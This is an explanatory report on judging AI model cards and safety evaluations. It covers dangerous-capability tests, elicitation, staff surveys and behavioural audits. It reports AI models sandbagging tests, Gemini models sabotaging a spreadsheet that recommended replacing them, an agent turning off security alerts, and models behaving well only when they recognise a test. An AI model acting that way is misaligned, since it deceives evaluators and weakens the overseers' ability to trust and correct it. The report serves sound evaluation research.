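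Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, checked whether 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, covered each of 11 topics in detail, only mentioned it, or left it out. More than 90% of the cards covered architecture, performance measures and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability (how the model arrives at its outputs). The paper reports that coverage of safety-critical categories was often below 50%, but among the figures it gives, only the one for interpretability is that low.

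The gap is wider in the second part of the study. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models find and score the public documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of under $3. The documentation lost 148 of the 200 points available for deception tests (74%), 62% of those for hallucinations (confident falsehoods) and 58% of those for child safety. The leading laboratories did much better overall, and xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%. The scoring models relied on web searches, so they may have deducted some points because they missed documents.

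*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a larger sample, the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. All but two had a card. About 75% had fields specifically about safety, and 21% had an acceptable use policy. More popular models were no better documented. The safety figure is based partly on keywords, and Chae and colleagues warn that many safety sections contain only a general disclaimer, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without saying how anyone tested it.

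These percentages mostly describe models that anyone can download, many of them small, so they are a poor guide to a card from OpenAI or Anthropic. More generally, a card can include a test that reveals little about the model. OpenAI included its standard test of disallowed content in the GPT-5 card while saying that recent models score almost perfectly on it and that it no longer gives a useful signal. The card would get credit for that test on a checklist, even though the result is almost no evidence about a new model.

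Whether an outsider could repeat a test is a closer measure of quality. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the report lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported the same test, the developers had given none of these settings and the outsiders had given 16.6% of them. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was no other result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported results, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in about half of the groups.

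Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies on methods as well as topics. For instance, it records which tools a model had during a test and which baselines the company used. But a company could disclose its method completely and still have chosen a test that was too easy or drawn a conclusion that the result doesn't support.

### Late and missing cards

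None of the points in the Atlas depend on when a developer published its card, yet a card that comes out after a release can't help anyone who had to decide earlier whether to use the model or object to it. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, in apparent violation of promises it made to the US government in 2023 and in later international agreements. Google's spokesperson didn't answer questions about whether the company had submitted the model to the British or American government's AI safety institute. Google published a card later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that month without one, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, when customers already had the model. A missing card matters less if the developer has already documented a stronger model, provided that it has ranked the two correctly.

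In 2026 some of the gap lay between first use and general release. *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* (The Indian Express) reported that Google began giving Argon to trusted cyber defenders on September 30, with paying customers to follow. Google DeepMind dates the model card October 13, the same day that *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to the model's safety. That date is for the card's latest update, so Google may have posted an earlier version. If it didn't, outside users had the model for 13 days with no card. The delay is easier to defend than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro because these users were a small, vetted group. Internal use can start even earlier, as it did by six weeks with Claude Mythos Preview.

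### The two documents on Gemini 4 Argon

Google split its account of Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report. In thezvi, Mowshowitz welcomed the format, but a reader who stops at the card will learn little about the argument for release. He sums up the card's scores on safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". Google writes in the card that the results of its testers' attempts to break the model "satisfied required launch thresholds", a phrase Mowshowitz did not find comforting.

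The long report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers far more. Google added assessments of how much of its AI research it has automated, the risk of losing control of its models, and how the models tend to behave. The contents list also shows sections on elicitation, independent external testing and attacks against the safeguards. The report would do very well on a checklist, but Mowshowitz found it frustrating because Google often gave details he didn't need and scores whose meaning he couldn't work out.

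The omission that matters most for the release argument concerns safeguards. Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" its thresholds for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and evading human oversight. A model can approach a threshold without reaching it, but Google's case still depends on the safeguards rather than on a lack of ability. Mowshowitz says that Google kept its description of them vague to protect trade secrets. Google gives five pages to its safeguards and access rules and another eight to testing the protections against misuse. Those eight pages deserve more of a reader's time, because a vague description of a filter matters less if the filter held up when people tried to get past it.

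Mowshowitz didn't think Argon was dangerous enough to raise an alarm, and he found most of what he read unsurprising. His complaints about comparisons and vagueness are reasons to be less sure of Google's argument, but he didn't offer them as proof that the release was wrong.

### Developers' reasons for withholding detail

Developers have several good reasons to leave things out. A full account of a weapons test could help someone build the weapon. Describing a defence in full could also help attackers defeat it, which is why OpenAI says it doesn't describe all of GPT-5's protections against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. Secrecy can also keep a test useful. OpenAI has not published one of its sets of biology questions, so later models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. Companies also want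 to protect trade secrets, which is the reason Anthropic gave Stanford for most of its blank answers.

Readers can check whether a developer's reason for leaving something out fits the omission. Attackers gain almost nothing, and competitors little, from knowing which checkpoint a developer tested, whether the safeguards were on, or how the previous model scored, so a developer has no obvious excuse for omitting these facts. Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding the mix of training data, and Anthropic had a point when it told Stanford CRFM that naming the sources of its licensed data would not necessarily make its development more responsible. Training on written reasoning is an intermediate case, because the method may be valuable to a rival, but saying whether the developer used it reveals much less.

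A developer with a good reason to leave something out can still mark the gap, as Anthropic did with the redactions in its risk assessment for Mythos Preview, so that readers know something is missing and roughly why. Without such marks, readers may not know to ask about what was left out.

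## Judging whether dangerous-capability tests support the conclusion

To infer pandemic risk from a virology test score, a developer has to name a threat, choose a task that stands in for a difficult part of it, bring out the model's full ability on that task (elicitation), and score the attempts. It then has to compare the score with what people can do and say which result would have changed its decision. If one of these steps is weak, the conclusion about risk may still be true, but other evidence has to support it.

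### From a score to a claim about risk

In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports one test that includes nearly all of these steps. The threat is that someone uses the model to make a biological weapon. The stand-in task is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions with images. Anthropic used the hardest version, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. Human experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic set that score in advance as the test's threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%, and Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards that its policy required for that level of ability.

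A reader can follow all this and still doubt that the task represents the threat. Making a virus takes hands-on skill as well as knowledge. Anthropic is unsure how much that skill matters and how far help measured in a test carries over to the real world. It also says it has a limited understanding of the people who might attempt an attack, partly because it lacks access to some of the relevant information. On another SecureBio test, about unusual kinds of biological engineering, Opus 4.6 scored 60%, while biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on a sample of the questions. Yet Anthropic could not say what score should cause concern. A model that scored badly would probably be no help with a new weapon, but a high score doesn't show that a model could help.

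The format of a test can hide a model's progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI tested o3 on an easier version of the VCT, in which each question had one correct answer. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%. When SecureBio later ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Leaving out the human baseline can hide how good a model already is. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. (The comparison was unfair to the humans on the VCT, because they had taken the harder version.)

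Developers can also change the threshold at which a test result counts as an important sign of growing ability. Anthropic did so in the trial where biologists write a protocol for recovering a virus. In earlier rounds, the threshold was an average below 4.5 critical errors. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered it to 1.8 after consulting experts, because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 errors. Two months later, users of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have counted as an important sign under the old threshold but did not under the new one.

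Anthropic published the new figure before it gave even its own staff access to Mythos Preview, so it was probably not reacting to that model's score. The stricter figure may also be the better one. But 4.3 errors is less reassuring given that the benchmark used to be 4.5.

### Stein-Perlman's critique

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website about AI companies' safety practices, argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually skipped the most important steps. Models often scored well on dangerous-capability tests, he wrote, but companies rarely explained why the results still showed that the models were safe. He also argued that companies elicited their models' abilities poorly, so the true abilities were greater than reported, and outsiders could not tell by how much.

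Stein-Perlman's example of a missing explanation is OpenAI's biology testing of o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats, an ability that would put them over its High threshold. OpenAI reported results from four tests. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", and o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just under the threshold, or say what result would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman thought the results seemed to suggest a dangerous ability and certainly didn't rule one out.

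His main example of poor elicitation concerns software. Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. One of its tests used part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the previous version, Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21, but METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but he allowed that there might be a good reason and wanted Anthropic to give it.

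The number of attempts counted can matter as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, where the model had one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Meta concluded from low scores on some hacking tests that its models were not dangerous, but other researchers then repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised one set of scores from 5% to 100%.

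A model that beats experts on written questions may still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work, so the four biology tests don't show that o3 was dangerous. That is a fair defence of OpenAI's conclusion, but the evidence for the conclusion is still missing. OpenAI was claiming that o3 lacked an ability, so it needed a result that a capable model would not have produced, such as a trial in which novices used o3 and still failed.

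Counting the best of several attempts is not always right either. A programmer can run ten versions of some code and keep the fastest, but someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to find out whether one protocol works, so having ten helps much less. Scoring a single attempt may therefore be sensible for virus-growing tasks but a poor measure for AI research or hacking.

Stein-Perlman also calls his elicitation examples cherry-picked, because public information did not allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that leading companies made large errors, but not how common those errors were. He accepts that Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its test was worthless as evidence.

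### The comparison with STREAM

Reed and colleagues made a more systematic review in October 2025, although they assessed what developers reported and not the quality of the tests. They chose the cards for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were published between April and June of that year and were among the most detailed available. They checked every chemical and biological benchmark in those cards against STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write.

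STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, the human baseline or other reference point, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, because expert-graded and model-graded tests call for different details, so the overall count is out of 23. Two analysts judged most tests separately, then worked with the third author to settle their disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

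For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one test in the cards met the criterion at least partly, and for eight, at least one test met it in full. No individual test met nearly as many. The best-reported test in the Claude 4 card met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly. In the o3 card, one test met 11 of the 20 that applied to it and another met 8 of 22. The best-reported test in the Gemini card met 5 of 19. The developers often omitted different information, even for the same test. Google gave confidence intervals for the VCT but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no intervals. Each could have improved its card considerably by including what the other two reported.

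None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria. For example, no developer printed an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely which results would have falsified its conclusion. The study therefore supports Stein-Perlman's complaints about elicitation and about what would have changed the developer's mind, for chemical and biological tests.

Reed and colleagues accept that a company may have good reasons to weigh all its evidence together instead of fixing a pass mark for each test, and that it may not want to tell attackers or competitors exactly how it elicited its model's best performance. They suggest that such a company publish an indicative, non-binding set of results that would have raised its estimate of the risk, and show the details of its elicitation to an independent group that can vouch for them. STREAM did not yet cover trials with human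 participants or open-ended testing by experts, which often provide developers' best evidence, and three cards from 2025 are weak evidence about the cards of late 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

### What later cards have answered

Anthropic has since addressed several of these complaints. For Opus 4.6, it ran each of its autonomy tests 30 times and reported the best score for most of them. It counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of 30 attempts. It also tested several checkpoints, including some without safeguards, and used the highest score among them. It stated a threshold next to the result for most of the biology tests.

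In one trial, Anthropic split 20 molecular biologists with PhDs into a group with the model and a group with only the internet, and gave them up to 20 hours to plan new kinds of biological work. Anthropic said beforehand that it would change its mind if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to work. Because Anthropic stated its standard, someone who disagrees with its conclusion can say exactly which part was too demanding.

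Some of the criticism no longer applies to OpenAI because it accepts that its models have the abilities in question. It rated GPT-5.5 High for biology and GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so it no longer needs tests to rule those abilities out.

Developers have made less progress explaining how separate results add up to a decision. Mowshowitz asked in November 2026 what number would have changed Anthropic's view that Mythos 5.2 could not help create new weapons, repeating a question Stein-Perlman had asked 17 months earlier.

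### Saturation

Once models can pass a test that was meant to rule out a dangerous ability, the test is saturated, and the developer loses a piece of evidence. By February 2026, Anthropic had lost much of this evidence. Its model Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic wrote that it could no longer use its current benchmarks to track progress in hacking. The model passed the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set, which no earlier Claude model had done. It scored 0.61 on a set of AI research tasks where a score below 0.60 would have ruled out the ability to replace a junior researcher. It also crossed most of the thresholds on an older set of AI research tasks, which Anthropic decided to stop using.

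Retiring a saturated test is reasonable, but a developer could cite a test while models fail it and drop the test when they pass, so that no result ever counts against a release. To avoid this, the developer can use harder tests or take on the duties that come with the threshold while it is unclear whether the model has crossed it. Readers can also check whether the developer has already rejected a test that it cites. Stein-Perlman found that, in its Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic had called a biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. In the Claude 4 card, Anthropic said that its models were below the threshold on that benchmark and did not mention the earlier statement.

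### The survey of 16 staff

With its AI research tests saturated, Anthropic asked its staff for their opinions. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Sixteen members of technical staff assessed whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given better tools and supporting software. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

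Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. It had reason to, because several seemed to have contradicted themselves, for example by also saying the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It gave the final result as none out of 16 and based its decision mainly on that.

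METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several faults in the survey. The lowest probability option was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at zero would have given the same answer. The opening line told staff that the survey was a main input to the threshold decision, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR had also found earlier that people are bad at judging how much AI affects their own work. One of the five employees never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so "none out of 16" was not quite accurate.

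METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that pointed towards danger, which is a problem even if nobody felt pressured. If five of the 16 people misunderstood the question or changed their minds, some of the other 11 might have done so too.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence, after months of public use, of credible reports that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's risk report. The months of public use came after the release, so they can support the conclusion now but don't justify Anthropic's confidence in February.

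A mistake would have mattered less than all this suggests. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to meet a certain security standard and publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. It already applied the security standard to Opus 4.6, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage within days of the launch because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. It said the model was in a "gray zone" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. In his thezvi post *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the release but thought Anthropic's process was breaking down and could not be relied on to get the right answer for Opus 5.

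### What Anthropic used for Opus 5

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, it set aside its AI research tasks, as it had for Mythos Preview, because the model exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them. It concluded on two other grounds that Opus 5 did not cross the capability threshold.

Anthropic's more important reason was its staff's daily use of Opus 5. They had worked with the model extensively before its release, and it did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers, "especially relatively senior ones". Anthropic's other reason was that it saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on an index combining 40 benchmarks, statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's 161.3. Internal measures of productivity and usage did not jump when Opus 5 arrived, though Anthropic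 published only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

The attention to pace is an improvement. METR had objected that the February argument considered only full automation, when AI that ran all the experiments under human direction could also speed up progress dangerously. But the evidence about replacing staff became harder to check. The February survey was flawed, but METR could criticise its question, number of respondents and answers. For Opus 5, Anthropic instead reported an overall impression. Mowshowitz complained in his thezvi post *Claude Opus 5* that the company was "going on vibes" and showed no signs of fixing this.

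In its defence, people who use a model all day see it do the work in question, which may be more informative than an artificial task. Opus 5 was also about as capable as a model Anthropic had already assessed, so it needed less new evidence.

The two cards also use different thresholds. In February, the threshold was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. By July, Anthropic was applying the new version of its policy, under which the threshold was whether the model could replace its whole research staff or dramatically accelerate progress. A model could meet the February threshold without meeting the July one, so "does not cross" in both cards doesn't show that Opus 5 was still unable to do a junior researcher's job. The phrase "especially relatively senior ones" leaves open whether it could.

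### What zero successes can show

Even a test that models still fail may prove less than it seems to. Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated network 20 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and each has a probability *p* of success, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. An attacker with that rate would have a 78% chance of getting in at least once in ten attempts.

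More attempts bring the limit down. When a large number of attempts all fail, the limit is roughly three divided by that number, so 300 failures give about 1%. Even 1% may be too high if an attacker can fail without consequence, because 100 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once 63% of the time. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed a simulated attack 16 times and later succeeded once in 30 tries. It may not have improved in between, because a model with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail 16 times in a row more often than not.

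This calculation accounts only for chance. It puts an upper limit on how often the model would succeed with the prompt, tools, time and safeguards that the testers used, but an attacker can choose a different setup. If the testers left out a tool that the task requires, the model will fail all 300 attempts just as it would fail 20, and the calculation will give a limit of 1% for something the model could do easily with the tool. The extra attempts make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

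Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setup can matter. On the task of making code run faster, the model's best result was a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work) and 427-fold with an experimental one. The first result falls just short of what an expert would achieve in a day (200-fold), while the second exceeds what an expert would achieve in a week (300-fold). More runs with the standard scaffold would not have revealed this difference.

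Weak elicitation also affected the case that Opus 5 was less useful than Mythos 5 for biological weapons. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5 because it didn't consider the model an advance on Mythos 5. The two models scored about the same on the automated biology tests, so Anthropic relied partly on a small experiment to separate them. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 tried twice, delivering 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second time, when it stopped responding for the last eight hours.

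Mowshowitz was not persuaded. He argued that what matters is what a smart user can get out of the model, and no smart user would let it idle for eight hours without stepping in or trying again. There were also only two independent attempts, and failing both is compatible with a true success rate of up to 78%. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run such experiments at scale. The failures do show a real weakness in the model when it works alone, but an attacker could step in to help it.

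A model might also fail on purpose, which testers call sandbagging, perhaps because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 look for signs of this in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. Researchers read the transcripts it flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. By the same calculation as before, at most about 0.3% of the transcripts contained sandbagging that the check would catch. Anthropic warned that subtle sandbagging, which the model never mentioned in its reasoning, could easily go undetected. Mowshowitz suggested comparing a model's scores on dangerous tasks with its scores on harmless tasks that need similar skills. If a model is excellent at ordinary virology but oddly poor at the dangerous kind, testers should find out why before they count the failure as evidence of safety.

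## Judging tests of how the model behaves

A developer has to show how a model is likely to behave as well as what it can do. Testers can measure ability by telling the model to do its best, but telling it to misbehave shows only whether it follows instructions. To test behavior, they have to give the model a chance to misbehave, let it choose, and then argue that it would make the same choice after release.

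In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, two questions she learned to ask of biology papers. Tests of behaviour nearly always measure the model's conduct in a setting that the developer built or was watching.

### Where the evidence comes from

In a **simulated scenario**, testers give the model a task, some tools and an opening to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the failures the company tested for in its GPT-6.2 cards, including getting round explicit restrictions, hiding obstacles from the user, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. Because the scenarios are fixed, a developer can run them on each new model to see whether a known fault has got worse, but they won't reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for.

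The wording of a scenario can also cause the fault. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a test in which Google DeepMind researchers asked Gemini models to summarise a budget spreadsheet that recommended replacing them. The models committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. When the researchers removed a sentence about wiping the model's weights, the rate fell to 0.2%. This may mean that the models were mostly reacting to a melodramatic prompt, though one of the researchers, replying to comments, argued that a model this sensitive to particular phrases is effectively misaligned anyway, since people will never avoid all of them.

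The same team built more realistic tests from coding tasks in Google's own safety research software. Each task gave the model a chance to weaken a safeguard, which a well-behaved model would have no reason to do. The researchers consider it strong evidence of misalignment if a model does so unprompted. Passing is weaker evidence of good behavior, because a model that ignores one opportunity may take another.

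**Automated auditing** covers far more situations. One AI model, the auditor, probes the target model by playing the user and inventing the tools' responses, and another model scores what happened. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored roughly 30 aspects of behaviour, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party summary of that part of the card. The auditor is good at finding faults because it can rewind a conversation and try another approach.

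Audits are much worse at showing how common a fault is. The DeepMind team found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of scenarios with its usual auditor and up to 8% with one set up to attack the model. Neither figure predicts how often a customer will see such behaviour, because the researchers chose the scenarios. Comparisons between models are also risky. Anthropic warns that one model may have a lower failure rate than another partly because the auditors never found the version of the setup that would have made it fail. When an audit produces an alarming transcript, Anthropic asks whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way there.

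**Review of internal use** avoids the problem of invented tasks. OpenAI found that one of its agents had turned off security alerts after misreading a user's instruction, a mistake a test writer might never have imagined. But the company acknowledges that it sees only what its monitors detect, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work differs from its customers'. When a safeguard blocks an action, the company also can't learn what the model would have done next.

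A misbehaviour rate from internal monitoring is a minimum, because monitors can miss cases. If they catch half of all misbehaviour, the true rate is twice the reported one. Readers therefore need an estimate of the share that monitors catch, which developers can provide. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes OpenAI testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents.

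Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine the model's **internal states** for signs of what it is representing as it works. This can reveal things the model leaves out of its written reasoning, including that it is behaving well only because it thinks someone is watching. But researchers may misread these signs, and a sign that accompanies a choice did not necessarily cause it.

### How recognising a test hides misbehaviour

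All these methods depend on the model acting in the test as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can change how it acts. An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases. It recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other 20% it behaves as it would in real use, so testers see a failure rate of 20% × 2%, or 0.4%. In 500 tests they should expect about 2 failures instead of 10. They would have a 13% chance of seeing no failures, compared with about 1 in 24,000 if the model recognised none of the tests.

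Ordinary statistics won't reveal this error. With 2 failures in 500 tests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. Running more tests would narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

Now suppose that the developer's next model misbehaves more often but is also better at spotting tests:

| | Real failure rate | Tests recognised | Failure rate in tests | Expected failures in 500 tests |
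|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evaluation awareness | 2% | 0% | 2% | 10 |
| First model | 2% | 80% | 0.4% | 2 |
| Next model | 3% | 90% | 0.3% | 1.5 |

The developer could honestly report that misbehaviour had fallen by a quarter when it had actually risen by half.

If testers knew which tests the model had recognised, they could discard them. For the first model, that would leave about 2 failures in 100 tests, giving the correct rate of 2%. The interval would be wide, from about 0.2% to 7%, but it would include the true rate. But testers can't be sure they have found every recognised test, because a model's output may not show that it recognised one. The unrecognised tests may also differ from the rest, for instance by offering less tempting opportunities to misbehave.

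A good test result is evidence that a model is good only if a bad model would have been less likely to produce it. After reading the Claude 4 card, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist worried in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that Anthropic would have observed the same things if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was such a model, but said that very little of this doubt came from evidence in the card.

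Experiments provide evidence that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described two experiments in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. The model acted covertly more often when they removed the parts where it recognised a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. Both effects were partial, so the model's good behaviour did not depend entirely on thinking that it was in a test.

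This problem kept Apollo from reaching a formal conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model showed so much evaluation awareness that Apollo did not think its tests could reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. The lack of a conclusion is best treated as missing evidence, not as a finding that the model was safe or dangerous.

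Newer models appear to be even more aware of being evaluated. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools went through the audit transcripts, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings showed a link between the awareness and a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

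cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure awareness and with admitting that it lowers confidence in the results. The complaint is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of what the awareness did to the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't tell readers whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, so they can't make even the rough correction in the example above. cheema also found the wording and disclosure too unclear to be sure how common awareness was in the audits.

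### Awareness can also make a model look worse

The example assumes that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, but OpenAI recently found the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations, taken from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The test measured whether an agent working on a long task respects a warning it comes across.

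All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the gap as between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones. (So they were sometimes wrong about real work, too.)

The model's success depended on what kind of test it thought it was in. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% where it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the genuine warning for an attack. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while naming the right objective substantially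 raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

The study covers one kind of test and six models from one company, and Infobae reports that the match between test and real cases was approximate, so it doesn't show that models are generally safer than their tests suggest. Respecting a warning also differs from sabotage, where a model with something to hide would have a reason to behave well under observation. But the study does show that readers can't assume true rates are worse than reported ones. Models that did better on this test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI didn't see the reversal in the table above, although it is possible.

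Google's models show a similar mixture. The DeepMind researchers found that recognising a test usually made earlier Gemini models act more safely, but sometimes made them misbehave, for example because they concluded that the test measured their skill at deception and that they ought to pass it. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* sorts such cases by what Gemini thought the situation was. When Gemini suspected a trap designed to catch it breaking safety rules, it avoided unethical actions. Asked whether recognising a test makes behaviour better or worse overall, one of the DeepMind researchers replied that any average would depend heavily on the choice of scenarios.

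Gemini 4 Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors, and the evidence on how far this affects its results is mixed. In one passage of its reasoning, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler because doing so would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Such evidence is hard to interpret because the choice was right, which counts in Argon's favour, but the stated reason was the risk of exposure by researchers, which might not deter the model when it expected none to be looking.

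Google's Argon report has a subsection on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which takes up at most about one of the report's 217 pages. The chapters on cybersecurity and manipulation have no subsection with that title, although Google assesses Argon's alignment and its ability to evade oversight elsewhere. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching Google's threshold for stealth and situational awareness, so readers have reason to want this analysis for every behavioural result that supports the release.

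### What developers do about it

The most direct response is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic has updated Petri, its automated auditing tool, so that models are less often suspicious of its simulated scenarios. DeepMind uses real internal code for the same purpose. Greater realism helps, but OpenAI expects to have to keep improving it, because an environment that fools one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

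*Eval-suspicion (without full eval-awareness) probably still changes model behavior a lot* discusses a model that could pick out the test 79% of the time when shown a test transcript beside a real one, compared with 50% for guessing. It argues that even a faint suspicion of being tested might deter a model from misbehaving if it would lose a lot by getting caught. A DeepMind researcher described the result of this kind of comparison as an upper limit on awareness, and possibly a loose one, because a model that sees both transcripts has a much easier job than one that meets a single situation at work. That seems right about recognition, but testing the argument about suspicion would take an experiment on behaviour.

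Researchers can suppress a model's awareness of being tested to check whether that awareness improved its score. They use interpretability tools to find the internal pattern that distinguishes tests from real use, then weaken it while the model works. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If misbehaviour rises sharply, the original score was too good. If it hardly changes, the score is more trustworthy, provided that the intervention removed the awareness, which is hard to check. When other researchers tried a similar method on OpenAI's o3, the model behaved better on some tests and worse on others. Changing a model's internal activity may also affect more than its awareness, so the altered model may no longer represent the released one.

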